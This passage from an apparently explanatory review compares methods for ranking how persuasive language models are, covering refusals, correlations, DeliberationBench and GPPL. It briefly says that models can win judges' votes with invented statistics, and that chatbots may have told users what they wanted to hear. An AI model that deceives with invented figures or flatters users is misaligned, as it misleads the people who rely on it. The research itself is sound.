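| Eight reliable methods | 0.25 |
| After correcting for measurement noise | 0.29 |
| Without refused or empty attempts | 0.34 |
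| After removing the effect of general capability | 0.15 |
| Only the ten models run locally, mostly smaller ones | 0.35 |
| Only the five frontier models | 0.00 |
| Only the five methods for rational persuasion | 0.56 |
| Only the three methods for manipulation | 0.03 |

The correction for noise makes little difference, so more test items would not make the rankings agree. One cause of the disagreement is that models refuse some tasks. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt to persuade. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which it had to trick someone into saying a secret word. Those refusals account for more than half of the increase from 0.25 to 0.34.

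Some refusals are less obvious. When asked to support a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a correction instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did as asked, the simulated reader accepted the false answer 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. Counting only paragraphs that followed the instruction raised this method's average correlation with the others from −0.26 to 0.38. A model can therefore score low because it is unwilling to manipulate people, even if it would be good at it.

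General capability also affects the rankings. When models were tested on arguing for opinions, their ranking correlated at 0.90 with their ranking on general benchmarks. For false claims, the correlation was −0.57 because the more capable models declined to argue for them more often. Some methods therefore produce similar rankings partly because they all measure general ability.

The split between rational persuasion and manipulation fits this explanation, but it is only suggestive. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried 18 ways of grouping the eight methods, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of attempts. The difference between convincingness and belief change doesn't explain the disagreement either, since methods that scored the same kind of outcome (the text, a belief or an action) correlated at 0.13, compared with 0.30 for methods that scored different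 kinds. The beliefs and actions were those of a simulated reader, so this result may not hold for people.

Anyone publishing a ranking should state the task, the prompt and how refusals were handled. Reporting refusals separately would let readers distinguish a model that argues badly from one that declines to argue.

### Convincing, true and legitimate

A high score for convincingness is not evidence that a text is true. Judges are usually told to ignore truth or have no way to check it, and a model can win votes with invented statistics. GPT-5.6 Sol's 91% success rate came entirely from paragraphs supporting false answers.

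A high score also doesn't show that a model influences people legitimately. Showing that requires a standard for good influence, and people who disagree about politics will disagree about which changes of opinion are good. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this problem by judging the process instead of the outcome. They use deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Pollsters record opinions before and after. People can accept this as a fair way to form opinions even if they disagree about which opinions it should produce.

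DeliberationBench measures the average change in people's opinions on 65 proposals after conversations with language models, and compares it with the change in earlier deliberative polls. The two were positively related for questions on both American politics (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no such relationship among people who had only talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues take this as some reason to think that the models' influence was desirable.

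The resemblance was incomplete, because the polls had brought the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together and the conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this. They also accept that similar changes of opinion can come from different processes, and that a chatbot with better information might rightly move people in the opposite direction from a poll. The polls and the experiment were both limited to the United States.

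Votes on convincingness do not contain the information this test needs, which is people's opinions before and after reading and an independent standard to compare them with. A model could write the most convincing texts and still move people away from the views they would reach after careful discussion.

### What GPPL would add

None of these studies uses GPPL. Pauli and colleagues trained a regression model, the PERSUASIO study used Bradley-Terry, Suttle and Lillis compared win rates, and Chen, Kalla and Le estimated attitude changes with linear regression. No published study appears to have applied GPPL to persuasive text written by language models, so its predicted benefits here are untested.

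The method has worked on other kinds of text. *Assisting Decision Making in Scholarly Peer Review* (2021) adapted the 2018 version by Simpson and Gurevych to rank papers submitted to a conference. The researchers turned each referee's ordering of papers into pairwise labels and used GPPL to score every submission. They chose GPPL because review scores are noisy and a conference may have fewer than a hundred submissions.

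With language models, GPPL would first score each text. The estimated gap between models A and B is then the average of A's mean scores minus the average of B's. If each model wrote n texts, the variance of this gap is

Σ Σ w_i w_j C_ij

where C_ij is the posterior covariance between the scores of texts i and j, and the weight w is 1/n for A's texts and −1/n for B's. The covariances matter because texts by the same model often resemble each other, so their scores may all be wrong in the same direction.

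This variance covers only the texts in the study. To generalise to new texts, the analyst has to add v_A/n + v_B/n, where v is the variance of the true scores among texts by the same model. With ten texts per model and v = 1 for both, this adds 0.2, so the standard error of the gap is at least 0.45, even if judges have voted so often that every score is exact. In the 2018 version of GPPL, a gap of 0.45 between two such models means that A's texts beat B's about 59% of the time. An analyst using GPPL therefore still needs many different arguments.

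Its main advantage would be in saving labels, because it can give provisional scores to a new model's texts before people have judged any of them. It could also estimate whether a model's advantage comes from features such as length or sentiment, or remains after allowing for them. To do this, the analyst adds a separate term for the author:

f(x) = t(x) + b(author of x)

Here t is the usual Gaussian process over the text, and b is an unknown number for each language model, with its own normal prior. If the features reveal which model wrote a text, t will absorb part of that model's effect, so the analyst should rank the models by their average total scores instead of by b alone.

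The greatest risk is that new texts differ from those in the training data. If the features capture the difference, GPPL falls back on its prior and reports high uncertainty, which is a safe failure. But the features may miss it. A model trained on comments from debate websites learns that bad spelling and heavy use of capitals often go with weak arguments. Almost everything a current language model writes is tidy and fluent, so it will resemble the better human comments on these features. GPPL could then give all such texts high scores with unjustified confidence, because it lacks the features that would separate a sound argument from an empty one.

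Any trained scorer has this problem, including the one by Pauli and colleagues, which was trained on the output of models released in 2023 and 2024. The remedy is to collect new human votes on a few hundred pairs that include texts by every model in the ranking, and check calibration separately for each author.
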